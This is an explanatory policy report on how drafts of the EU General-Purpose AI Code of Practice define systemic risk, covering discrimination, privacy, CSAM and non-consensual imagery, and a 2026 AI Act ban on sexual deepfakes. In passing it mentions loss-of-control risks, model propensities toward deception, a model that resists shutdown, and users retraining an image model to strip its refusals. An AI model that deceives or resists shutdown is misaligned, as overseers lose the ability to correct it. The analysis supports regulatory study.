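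The comparison is less decisive than CDT suggests. The International AI Safety Report doesn't apply the legal test in Article 3(65), so its use of "systemic" can't settle what the Act means by the word. The duty to take international approaches into account also doesn't require copying them. Still, the chairs made themselves more open to this criticism by deleting the consideration on international coverage in the same March 2025 draft. Under the second draft, recognition abroad would have counted in favour of treating privacy as a systemic risk.

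The chairs' other reason for shortening the list, that other rules deal better with some of the risks, works as an extra criterion, although it never appeared among the published considerations. CDT replies by going through the laws one at a time:

- **The AI Act's rules on AI systems.** Most of these apply to finished products, and a product built on a powerful model may fall outside the strict rules for high-risk systems. Where those rules do apply, the provider of the product must manage only the risks that it can reduce through design or technical information. It may have no way to correct a problem in the underlying model.
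- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** It's relevant to models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. CDT wanted the Code to standardise the safeguards.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model provider that doesn't run such a service has no such duty.
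- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" of large digital markets, and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

CDT makes a good case that these laws leave gaps. Most of them apply later, when somebody turns a model into a product or puts it on a platform, while Article 55 applies to the company that trained the model. But a gap in other laws doesn't by itself make a risk systemic under Article 3(65). If a risk doesn't meet that definition, the remedy would be to amend the law. The provider's duty under Article 55 applies to any risk that does meet it, even if another law also covers that risk.

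### A definition with more than one meaning

Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow at the Chair AI Regulation in Grenoble, traces the problem to the Act itself. According to *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* (2025), the Chair's summary of his paper, he finds the terms in Article 3(65) unclear and repetitive, especially "high-impact" and "significant impact". He thinks the article can be read in two ways, which raise different difficulties about where a risk comes from and how far it must affect the internal market.

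Karathanasis assesses the Code's taxonomy against five factors: impact on the market, impact on society, risks that combine the two, propagation from one sector to others, and dependence on context. He gives discrimination as an example of a listed risk, which suggests that he was working from one of the first two drafts. He is concerned that providers could exploit the ambiguity, for instance by conceding that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic, or by arguing that it fits none of the Code's categories.

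If he's right, the text allows several readings and requires neither the narrow one nor CDT's broad one. The ambiguity matters most for risks outside the mandatory list. A signatory must assess CBRN risks however it reads the definition, because the Code names them. But it can decide that privacy or discrimination risks don't meet the legal test, and the less precise the test is, the harder that decision is to disprove. He warns of this in his paper but doesn't show that any provider has done it.

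### Complaints from developers

CSIS expected civil society to ask for stricter measures and providers to call them too burdensome. Views on the taxonomy did not divide as clearly along those lines. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, wanted less attention to extreme dangers and more to the harms of everyday use, a position close to CDT's in part.

In *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024), Hugging Face objected to the "over-representation of remote and speculative risks" in the first draft. It considered CBRN risks remote, loss of control not clearly defined, and manipulation too dependent on context to measure in a model. It argued that automated AI research was at most a factor that could worsen other risks. Cyber offence and discrimination seemed better grounded to the company, though it had doubts about how to measure them outside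 a particular use.

Hugging Face thought the list missed the main danger, which was unintended harm from companies deploying immature systems on a huge scale. It gave the example of AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the one that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. It also mentioned systems that governments might rely on to assess who is entitled to unemployment benefits.

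These examples rest on a different idea of "high-impact capabilities". Hugging Face is concerned with systems that their makers market as capable enough for critical work but that then fail. The chairs take a narrower view, in which the danger comes from what an advanced model can do. A model that writes bad code for a power grid could cause enormous damage, but unreliability isn't a capability, and it isn't limited to the most advanced models.

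Hugging Face proposed three groups of risks instead: inappropriate deployment in critical settings, threats to information security from AI used at scale, and abuse that AI makes much easier to carry out in bulk. It also wanted independent researchers to do more to identify risks. It suspected that the draft had followed the priorities of large developers, whose safety policies already focused on many of the same dangers. The company had a commercial interest, since many of its users are small or open-source developers who would find complex evaluations expensive. This helps explain its emphasis on cost, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

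By March 2025, four risks remained on the mandatory list. Hugging Face's *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) accepted one of them, cyber offence, as concrete and measurable, but said that a provider could not demonstrate proper care over the other three because there was no scientific consensus on how to assess them. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario". It asked the chairs to move all three to the consideration list, at least until the Code's next review in two years. The final Code kept them on the mandatory list.

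The judgements about particular dangers concerned the models of early 2025, and a provider today would have to check them against newer models, but the point about measurement doesn't depend on the date. If nobody knows how to test for a risk, a provider required to assess it can write long documents and learn little. The second draft's practical considerations partly addressed this concern, but the chairs had dropped them. However, requiring consensus first would leave out new and severe dangers until they were well understood, possibly after they had done harm. The final Code's recitals apply the precautionary principle particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

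ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, wanted a narrower list for another reason. In its reply to the AI Office's survey, it asked the chairs to include only foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI in question. It saw no public benefit in covering hypothetical or unlikely uses, a point it repeated in several answers. It also asked for lighter duties for small companies and questioned whether fixed severity levels would suit every use.

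Article 3(65) already includes foreseeability, since it refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. Limiting the list to intended uses would be a much bigger change. It could exclude CBRN risks, because no developer intends its model to help with a nerve-gas attack, even though Recital 110 expressly mentions intentional misuse. A general-purpose model also doesn't have a short list of intended uses, so ACT's request makes more sense for a finished app with a defined purpose.

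### Two risks put through the test

A hypothetical example shows why the first essential characteristic matters. Suppose a provider is about to release a new model above the compute threshold. Its testers find that the model can reliably work out why an attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen has failed, which no earlier model could do. Extra help like this, beyond what a person could get elsewhere, is called "uplift". The testers also find that the model sometimes reveals personal details memorised from its training data. Smaller models do this at about the same rate, but the provider expects tens of millions of Europeans to use products built on the new one.

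| Characteristic in the final Code | CBRN uplift | Large-scale privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Yes, no earlier model gives this help | Doubtful, smaller models leak just as often |
| Significant impact on the Union market (essential) | Yes, through public health and security | Yes, through the rights of many people |
| Can spread across the value chain (essential) | Yes, if products built on the model keep the ability | Yes, products built on the model can inherit the fault |
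| Increases with capabilities | Yes | Not in this case |
| Increases with reach | Weakly, one determined user may be enough | Strongly |
| High velocity | An attack takes time to prepare, but an outbreak can spread fast | Usually gradual, unless someone extracts many records at once |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes, an epidemic could overwhelm hospitals and disrupt trade | Possibly, leaked details can lead to fraud and blackmail |
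| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes | Yes, nobody can reliably recall published data |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes | Only if a few people can extract data about many |

The privacy risk has two of the three essential characteristics and several of the contributing ones. If it fails the test, it does so only because older models share the problem. Under CDT's approach, the expected number of users would be a strong reason to classify the risk as systemic, and the provider would probably have to treat it that way.

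The practical considerations from the second draft would also have supported counting privacy risks as systemic, since international reports recognise these risks and a provider can test whether a model repeats personal data. Tests for CBRN uplift also existed, but Hugging Face doubted that they supported firm conclusions.

Suppose instead that the new model can work out who wrote anonymous posts by combining scattered clues, and earlier models could not. That privacy risk comes from an advanced capability, so it could pass the narrow test. Hugging Face had asked for research on this kind of ability to draw inferences about people. Whether a privacy risk fits the definition therefore depends on how the model causes the harm.

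The CBRN result could also change if anyone could download an older model that gave the same help with pathogens. On a strict reading, the risk might then no longer be specific to the frontier. But the final Code would still require the provider to assess it, because CBRN is one of the four specified risks, whereas the provider could stop assessing leaks of memorised data once it concluded that they lacked the first characteristic.

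## Large-scale discrimination

Discrimination was on the mandatory list for just under four months, and was the only one of the first draft's six risks to lose its mandatory status.

A language model can learn people's prejudices from the text they wrote. If a company uses the model to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, the model may rate some people lower because of their sex, ethnic origin or disability, even without being instructed to.

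### The wording in the four texts

In the European Commission's first draft, the last of the six entries reads in full, "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies." The closing words echo Recital 110, which refers to harmful bias and discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies". The chairs changed the meaning slightly by making societies the victims of discrimination, rather than saying that they face the risks it creates. It's hard to see how a model could illegally discriminate against a whole society.

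In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs rewrote the entry, adding a cause ("model propensities"), two examples and two exclusions. The first example is the "widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decision systems", which could lead to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. In the second, companies build applications on a biased model and so carry its discriminatory patterns into many other products. This example fits the part of the legal definition about risks that spread across the value chain.

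One exclusion is for lawful expression, the arts and the sciences, so a novelist's use of a model to write a bigoted character doesn't count as a systemic risk. The other is for "the intentional misuse of models". An employer who tells a model to reject every applicant over 50 is probably breaking the law, but the entry doesn't cover this. No other entry on that list excludes intentional misuse, and the entries on cyber offence and CBRN risks are largely about it.

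Bias also appears on the second draft's consideration list, as harm from "model malfunction or bias" under infrastructure and system reliability. The chairs didn't explain how this item relates to the mandatory entry. Presumably it covers biased behaviour that does damage without being illegal discrimination. They also gave no reason for rewording the mandatory entry, which they expanded from one line to a paragraph.

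The third draft reduces the entry to "risk to non-discrimination", the second of four examples under fundamental rights on the consideration list. The chairs dropped both exclusions and the conditions that the discrimination be large-scale and illegal. The article called "Non-discrimination" in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open-ended list of grounds that includes social origin and property. Assessing the risk became optional, but a signatory that chooses to assess it has, on paper, more to consider than under the second draft.

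A small part of discrimination stayed on the mandatory list, under harmful manipulation. The third draft's entry on that risk includes the exploitation of people on the basis of protected characteristics, which are traits such as age or disability that the law shields from unequal treatment. Fraud aimed at older people would be an example. In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues keep a similar phrase in the manipulation entry and list "non-discrimination" among the examples in Appendix 1.1, between freedom of expression and privacy. No specified risk, including harmful manipulation, covers a model that simply scores some applicants lower than others.

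### What CDT Europe wanted in December 2024

CDT Europe, the Brussels organisation of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked for a stronger entry on discrimination. In December 2024 it published comments on the first draft, arguing that the chairs had put their priorities in the wrong order. It expected providers to put most of their effort into the risks the Code named. The list began with cyber offence and CBRN risks, although CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much danger in those areas. Discrimination came last and was described "quite narrowly", despite a large body of research on bias in existing models. CDT Europe cited studies of prejudice against dialects, of race-based medical claims by language models, and of race and gender bias when GPT models handle hiring tasks.

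CDT Europe asked the chairs to delete "large-scale". It argued that the qualifier was unnecessary, because the Act already treats wide deployment as one of the main reasons these models are risky, and that it could lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities. The second argument is stronger, because if scale means the number of victims, discrimination against a community of a few thousand people may never count, however severe it is. The chairs could have avoided this problem by measuring scale by the number of decisions or deployments. Deleting the word would have changed less than CDT Europe hoped, because Article 3(65) still requires a significant impact and the ability to spread at scale.

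CDT Europe also wanted to delete "illegal", for several reasons. Nobody yet knew exactly how anti-discrimination law applied to these models, so a provider might interpret the word narrowly and test for too little. European equality bodies had been exploring grounds of discrimination that EU law doesn't yet cover, such as socio-economic status and health. The AI Act treats a person's economic situation as a possible vulnerability in one of its bans on manipulative AI. Finally, no other entry on the list required the harm to be illegal, and CDT Europe saw no special reason to require it only for discrimination.

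The comparison with the other entries is convincing, since the first draft covered persuasion and disinformation that may be legal. But the word "illegal" helps a provider separate wrongful discrimination from the lawful distinctions people often make, such as when an employer prefers applicants who speak Finnish for a job in Helsinki. Without a legal standard, the provider has to decide for itself which differences in treatment are wrong.

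CDT Europe's replacement would have covered bias in any highly consequential decision. CDT Europe took this test from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has special rules for automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. (CDT Europe cites Article 20, but the wording is in Article 22.) The replacement would have included decisions about hiring, credit and welfare, but not a model that makes poor film recommendations to some groups. It would also have moved the entry further from the Act's definition of systemic risk, because a decision can be very serious for one person without posing a risk to the EU as a whole.

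The chairs kept both qualifiers in the second draft. They put a note on lawful expression in the discrimination entry, which may have been a response to CDT Europe's separate request for more explicit protection of free expression. But CDT Europe had raised that concern about the entries on weapons, persuasion and disinformation.

In its comments on the first draft, the company Hugging Face counted discrimination among the better-evidenced risks. It warned that providers might handle these risks badly through "an entirely model-level context-agnostic approach", meaning that they would test the model without considering where people would use it.

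### A hiring model under each text

Suppose a provider releases a model above the compute threshold, and a software company uses it to build a tool that screens job applications. The 400 employers that use the tool receive two million applications a year in total, a tenth of them from one ethnic minority. The tool recommends 30% of the other applicants for interview, but only 27% of equally qualified minority applicants.

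Each employer gets about 500 applications a year from the minority and interviews about 15 fewer of these applicants because of the bias. Across all 400 employers, that comes to about 6,000 lost interviews a year. The provider could have found the problem before release by giving the model pairs of CVs identical except for the name. Suppose it did, and that its older models showed the same gap.

| Text | Does the provider have to assess the bias? | What the provider has to do |
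|---|---|---|
| First draft | Yes | Work out how the bias could lead to discrimination and how likely that is; set tiers of severity, including an intolerable one; test the model in a system like those people will use |
| Second draft | Yes | Set an unacceptable risk tier; describe and justify mitigations for each tier; estimate when its models will reach further tiers |
| Third draft | Only if the risk is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Record its selection of risks; if it selects this one, write a scenario, estimate the risk and set criteria for accepting it, with tiers optional |
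| Final Code | In full only if it identifies the risk as systemic | Draw on non-discrimination when listing possible systemic risks; if it identifies this one as systemic, develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and monitor it after release |

The second draft would have put the most pressure on this provider. If the provider decided, for example, that a gap of more than two percentage points between matched CVs was unacceptable, its model would exceed that limit, and it would have to explain how its mitigations brought the risk back down, with a margin of safety. It could pass by choosing five points instead, but it would have to justify that number. The chairs also wanted providers to define their tiers on a common scale where possible, which would have made a lax limit easier to spot.

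Under the third draft, the provider can point to its older models and say that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It then only has to document its selection of risks in the model report it gives the AI Office. CDT noticed that the provider also doesn't have to set a level of discrimination at which it would hold back the model. CDT added that independent assessors only have to review the risks the provider has identified, so they don't have to ask why discrimination is missing.

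A provider can use the same defence under the final Code, but it has to do more first. When it lists the risks that could be systemic, it has to consider serious incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office. If journalists had already exposed the same bias in a competitor's model, the provider would find it hard to leave discrimination off the list. It could still decide at the next step that the risk wasn't systemic.

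### The reasons the chairs gave

The European Commission's third draft contains no reason specific to discrimination for the shorter list. In their note on Appendix 1.1, the chairs give only the two general reasons, the capability test and overlap with other laws. They don't mention discrimination there, or in their opening statement, their introduction to the Safety and Security Section, or their notes on risk tiers and risk selection. They may have said more in the explainer and FAQs they published separately.

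The note must be at least partly about discrimination, since the chairs removed no other risk from the mandatory list in that draft. But they don't say whether discrimination failed the capability test, was better handled by other laws, or both. Critics who want it restored therefore can't tell whether they need to show that discrimination can come from advanced capabilities, that the other laws leave gaps, or both.

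The European Commission attributed the third draft's improvements to feedback on the second, without saying whether anyone had asked the chairs to remove discrimination.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a commentary on the third draft, describes a civil society workshop held under the Chatham House Rule, which bars identifying speakers. One participant reportedly spoke of needing to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The commentary links this to the chairs' decision to make risk tiers optional for risks outside the mandatory list. The remark fits the Commission's wider push for simpler rules, but it's anonymous and concerns requirements in general. The chairs never gave a political reason for moving discrimination, so the motive is an inference.

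### Bias as a tendency of the model

The chairs' best argument for removing discrimination is that it fails the capability test. Article 3(65) covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities, but bias is a propensity, and small and outdated models can have it too. In the second draft, the entry on manipulation already referred to risks "specific to high-impact capabilities", while the entry on discrimination referred to risks from propensities. Discrimination was therefore the obvious entry to remove once the chairs applied the test strictly. This account of their reasoning is a reconstruction, but it fits both drafts.

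However, the chairs must have thought that a risk caused by a propensity can still pass the test. The third draft's entry on manipulation includes the propensity of models to manipulate. Its entry on loss of control includes propensities related to deception and to alignment with human values, and says that such scenarios can emerge from "unintended model propensities". The European Commission's text of Recital 110 also lists model fairness among the things that influence systemic risk.

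The chairs could answer that those propensities are dangerous only because of the capabilities that go with them. A model that resists shutdown isn't much of a threat if it can't do anything else. The same is true of bias. A prejudiced model does little harm while it is too unreliable to screen CVs, and the harm grows when employers start to rely on it. The main difficulty with listing discrimination as a systemic risk is that screening CVs may not need a frontier model. If a cheap model does this equally well and with the same bias, the risk comes from widespread use and has little to do with advanced capabilities.

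CDT's evidence on dialect prejudice supports the opposite view. The final Code's list of capabilities also includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", so the chairs evidently accepted that some harms to rights can arise from a model's capabilities. A provider would have to test whether this applies to its own model.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025), an early draft, argues that the problem lies in the Act. It warns that discrimination at scale may fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk because the definition focuses on the most advanced models, and it calls for a broader assessment of systemic risk. It also asks whether large-scale manipulation is specific to those models. If it isn't, the same reasoning could exclude manipulation, which the chairs kept on the mandatory list.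 The paper largely accepts the narrow reading of the law and treats the result as a reason to change the law.

Their own account of systemic risk starts from how failures spread. Research on financial crises has long focused on interactions between institutions, and they apply this focus to AI. One of their categories is the failure of a single model that many organisations have adopted. One of their criteria is collective harm, which is greater than the sum of the harms to individuals.

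In the hiring example, an applicant whom one of 400 recruiters rejects unfairly may do better with the next if each recruiter has different prejudices, but may get the same unfair score everywhere if all 400 use the same model. By this standard, the bias looks systemic even if the model is quite ordinary. The disagreement over discrimination is hard to settle with better measurements because the two sides use different criteria for whether a risk is systemic.

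### Harm that appears in deployed systems

The chairs' reference to the Act's chapters on AI systems suggests another reason, though they didn't state it. When an employer uses a model in hiring, whether the model's bias leads to illegal discrimination depends on the job, the employer's criteria, whether a person reviews the results, and national law. The provider may know none of this when it releases the model. Hugging Face's doubts about testing without context are consistent with this explanation.

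But the employer is often in a worse position to notice the problem. In the example, each employer would see a gap of about three percentage points, with a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a difference due to chance) of about two, so it couldn't tell bias from chance. Across all two million applications, the standard error falls to about a tenth of a point, and the gap would be unmistakable. The software company might have that data, and the provider could run its own test with matched CVs. If only the employers are responsible, 6,000 people a year could lose an interview without anyone detecting a pattern.

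Discrimination also shares its dependence on context with risks that stayed on the list. The damage from a cyberattack, for example, depends on the victim's defences. All four texts deal with this by asking providers to consider the systems that people will build with the model. In the European Commission's first draft, signatories had to make sure that their tests could assess the model in a system representative of its foreseeable uses.

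*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, including specialists in discrimination and bias, on 27 measures for reducing systemic risks. In every risk area, more than 60% agreed on the merits of three steps a provider can take: sharing reports of safety incidents, having outsiders audit a model before release, and assessing its risks before release. These expert opinions count against the idea that a provider can only wait and see what its customers do, though they don't prove that an audit would have closed the gap in the hiring tool.

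Companies that build on a model may lack the information they need to deal with bias themselves, even when they want to. CDT pointed out that under the third draft, providers had to document how they looked for biases in their training data but didn't have to share this documentation with those companies. A general promise to share information "necessary" for understanding a model's limitations might cover it, but CDT doubted that providers would share it unless the Code required them to.

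It would be sensible for the provider to measure and report the model's tendencies, and for the company that deploys the model to check whether its own use is lawful. The second draft's considerations allowed for this split. The argument about deployment is a reason to limit what providers must fix, but it doesn't excuse them from measuring the model's tendencies.

### Other laws against discrimination

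Two of the laws the chairs cite, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, have little to do with the hiring tool. The chairs don't mention the EU's equality directives, which prohibit discrimination in employment on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. These are the most obvious laws for an unfairly rejected applicant to use. But applicants would first have to suspect discrimination, and each sees only their own rejection.

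Hiring is a favourable case for the chairs' position. The AI Act classes tools that filter job applications as high-risk, so the software company would have to manage risks to fundamental rights and examine its data for bias. CDT argues that the duty to examine data doesn't reach the underlying model unless the same company provides both the model and the tool. Its other example is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires only of public authorities and some private bodies. Most of the 400 employers, if they are ordinary companies, wouldn't have to carry one out. The high-risk rules also start to apply later than the rules on models.

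The GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes entirely by automated means, which could protect applicants whom the tool rejects outright. It protects applicants less if a recruiter genuinely reviews the rankings before deciding, even though a biased ranking may still influence that recruiter.

The gaps are wider outside hiring software. If millions of people asked a general chatbot built on the same model what salary to request, and it suggested lower figures to women than to equally qualified men, the advice could lower women's pay across the labour market. No employer would have discriminated, and the chatbot would probably not be a high-risk system. Only the provider's duty to assess systemic risks applies directly to the model, and whether that duty covers such harm depends on the capability test.

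Overlap with other laws also doesn't explain why the chairs dropped discrimination but kept cyber offence, since hacking is already a crime. The chairs might reply that criminal law punishes hacking after it happens, while the AI Act has specific rules to prevent bias in certain products. That distinction is fair for hiring tools but doesn't apply to the chatbot.

The final Code does not make overlap with other EU laws a criterion for identifying systemic risks. Its recitals describe those laws as complementing the Safety and Security chapter, and none of the essential or contributing characteristics of a systemic risk depends on whether another law covers the same risk. To leave discrimination out, a signatory therefore has to conclude that the discrimination its model might cause isn't a systemic risk, and it can't rely on the GDPR or the high-risk rules alone.

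## Privacy, sexual abuse imagery and other harms that were never mandatory

Unlike discrimination, which was removed from the mandatory list, several other harms were never on it. The first draft included privacy violations, major accidents, environmental damage and economic instability among its examples of further risks, and the second added non-human welfare. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII) first appeared in a question to participants. NCII includes fake nudes of real people, which image generators can produce from an ordinary photograph.

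The chairs reworded most of these items at least once.

| Harm | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance | Privacy infringements and surveillance | Privacy and the protection of personal data | Privacy and the protection of personal data |
| CSAM and NCII | Open question | Example of illegal or harmful content, under fundamental rights | Separate item under fundamental rights | Example of illegal or harmful content |
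| Accidents and infrastructure | Major accidents; critical infrastructure | The same, plus model malfunction, control of physical systems and reliance on a few models | Major accidents; critical sectors and infrastructure | Major accidents; critical sectors and infrastructure |
| Economy | Economic security and stability | Economic stability | Financial system stability | Economic security |
| Environment | Environmental resources | The environment | The environment | The environment |
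| Non-human welfare | Absent | Listed beside the environment | Separate item | Listed |

The chairs didn't explain each of these changes. In the third draft, they made a general note that other laws deal better with some serious risks. They may be referring to some of these harms as well as to discrimination, since the laws they cite include the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

### Accidents, the economy and the environment

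The mandatory list covers only some damage to critical infrastructure. From the second draft onwards, the entry on cyber offence includes attacks on infrastructure, while unintended breakdowns stay among the optional risks. Suppose several electricity companies use the same model to forecast demand, and it makes the same mistake for all of them on a cold evening. The blackout could be as bad as one that hackers caused with a model's help, but hacking is the only one of the two risks that a signatory would always have to assess.

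One reason to treat the two differently is that a model becomes more useful to hackers as it becomes more skilled, whereas a bad forecast may come from a mediocre model that people trusted too much. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came closest to describing the blackout when it mentioned "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a small number of models. In the third draft, the chairs dropped that phrase and moved control of physical systems from the risks to the list of capabilities. Some accidents did become mandatory risks in that draft, because the chairs extended the CBRN entry from attacks to "attacks or accidents".

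The economic item changed more than the others. "Economic stability" could include sudden mass unemployment. The third draft's narrower term, "financial system stability", suits a different kind of event, such as a market crash after thousands of traders follow the same model's advice to sell. The final Code's "economic security" is broad again, and might also cover a country's dependence on a foreign supplier of AI. The Code doesn't define the term, so signatories have to decide what it covers.

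It's also unclear which environmental harms count. The first draft's "environmental resources" suggests the water and electricity that data centres consume. "The environment" could also include damage from using a model, such as when farmers across Europe follow its bad advice on pesticides. Article 3(65) of the AI Act doesn't mention the environment, so the third draft lists it under risks to society as a whole. Electricity use would be hard to fit into the rest of the definition, because emissions depend on the amount of computation and the source of power rather than on what the model can do.

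None of the texts defines non-human welfare either. The term most naturally refers to animals. For example, a model that ran thousands of poultry barns could raise output in ways that made the birds suffer. Article 3(65) doesn't mention animals, so a provider that wanted to treat animal suffering as a systemic risk would probably have to argue that it harms society as a whole.

### Privacy without surveillance

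The European Commission's first draft paired privacy with surveillance. In March 2025 the chairs kept privacy but replaced surveillance with the protection of personal data. That change favours problems with the data a model holds, such as private details it memorised in training, over surveillance, which people can carry out with a model that leaks no personal data.

Of the two, surveillance may have the better claim to be a systemic risk, because the danger comes directly from what models can do. An authority that wanted to read ten million private messages a day, at 20 seconds each, would need about 7,000 people working eight hours a day. A language model could do the same work with a handful of staff, and could also detect sarcasm, hints and political opinions that a keyword search would miss. But a cheap model might read messages well enough, and then the objection to including biased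 hiring tools would also apply to surveillance.

Privacy was optional from the start, so the Center for Democracy and Technology's complaint that the third draft made it optional is misleading. That draft did, however, weaken the wording for all the optional risks.

### The open question about sexual imagery

In the November 2024 draft, the chairs asked participants how the taxonomy should address AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. This was the only question in that part of the draft about particular harms. Five weeks later, the chairs included both among the additional risks, as examples of illegal or harmful content that threatens fundamental rights. In their note on the changes, they didn't mention the question or the participants' answers.

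The third draft lists child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as a separate item under risks to fundamental rights, and moves other illegal content to risks to society as a whole. The final Code puts the imagery and other illegal content back together in one phrase. The regrouping makes little practical difference. As with discrimination, the provider of an image-generating model has to consider CSAM and NCII when it lists possible systemic risks, but it can then conclude that they aren't systemic.

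If a provider does identify sexual abuse imagery as a systemic risk, it can use the Code's list of risk sources to decide what to examine: whether the model can process images and video, how the provider releases it, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The last two are linked because a provider can update the filters on a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

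### The case for making it mandatory

Children's rights campaigners wanted the chairs to take that choice away from providers. They made their case to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter whose first signatory is the 5Rights Foundation. The letter cites the International AI Safety Report, which counts CSAM and NCII among harms from general-purpose AI that are "already well established". On this view, it makes little sense to require providers to assess loss of control, which is largely a future danger, but not abuse that is already happening.

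The signatories also respond to explanations for the third draft, including one they attribute to the chairs' separate explainer, that the Code should make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already use. They reply that only one of the frameworks cited there makes a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. If so, a Code built on those frameworks would have the same gaps. However, a framework for extreme risks isn't a company's only safety policy, and a provider may deal with sexual imagery through its usage rules and filters.

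Another explanation was that such risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models. 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories have a stronger reply here, arguing that these risks depend on how a provider trains and fine-tunes the model. They also cite a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as evidence that providers can identify such hazards in practice.

The letter goes too far in calling the third draft a "downgrading" of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) to voluntary measures, because neither was mandatory in the earlier drafts. The chairs were also testing whether a harm is specific to high-impact capabilities, and evidence that it is common and serious does not show that. Small image generators, for example, can also produce fake nudes. The signatories reject the chairs' test as a misreading of the Act, and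 their case for CSAM and NCII largely depends on that objection being correct.

The chairs gave no answer specific to sexual imagery in their notes on the taxonomy. They kept it off the mandatory list in the final Code, but replaced "potential consideration" with a firmer duty to draw on the examples.

### The ban of December 2026

EU lawmakers later agreed to ban the imagery by amending the AI Act. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced non-consensual nudes that caused an international outcry. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) links that outcry to the agreement that negotiators from the Parliament and the Member States reached on 7 May. The Commission's original proposal to amend the Act, in November 2025, did not include a ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's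 summary, the Council added one in its negotiating position of March 2026, and the Parliament included an equivalent at the same time.

The Portuguese government notice *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições* reports that the Commission's annual review of the Act's prohibitions found a potential gap. Article 5, which lists the banned practices, didn't cover AI systems that generate these images. The Act therefore had no specific ban on such systems in March 2025, which weakens the chairs' argument from other laws, at least for this harm.

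*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5. The first concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second concerns child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

Neither prohibition bans every system that could produce such material. A company may not put a system on the market if:

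- generating the material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

Because of the second condition, the ban extends beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, another law firm's briefing. A general chatbot with weak filters can also break the law. If a determined user once gets past good filters, that alone doesn't break the law, but the company must then correct the problem.

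The ban applies to people who use a system only if they use it to make the material. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so when a private individual makes a fake nude, that is mainly a matter for criminal law.

The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish pictures, art that doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person, and realistic images that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, mentions a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini among the images that caused public outrage. This part of the Act would probably still allow that picture.

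The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same day, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps on their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

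UA.News reports a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the ban, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators. That count is too early to show whether the ban will work, but the lack of regulators is a more lasting problem.

### How the ban differs from a duty to assess a model

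The ban applies to AI systems, while the Code applies to the models inside them. The two also ask for different things.

| | Ban on AI systems | Assessment duty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that supply such systems, and deployers who use them to make the material | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Does the model have to be highly capable? | No | Yes, or of equivalent impact |
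| Does the harm have to be systemic? | No, one victim can be enough | Yes |
| What they must do | Not supply a system made for this purpose, and put reasonable safeguards on others that could foreseeably do it | Consider the risk and, if it is systemic, analyse it, test the model, reduce the risk and report to the AI Office |
| When it applies | When a company puts the system on the market or into service, and when someone uses it | Throughout the model's life, including development |

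Suppose a provider releases a powerful image model for anyone to download, and the model refuses to undress people in photographs. A small company retrains it to remove the refusals and sells the result as a nudifier app. The small company breaks the ban because the app exists to make these images. The original provider probably doesn't, if the retraining counts as a significant technical modification. But if the provider had identified non-consensual intimate imagery as a systemic risk, the Code would have required it to consider before release how easily others could remove the refusals.

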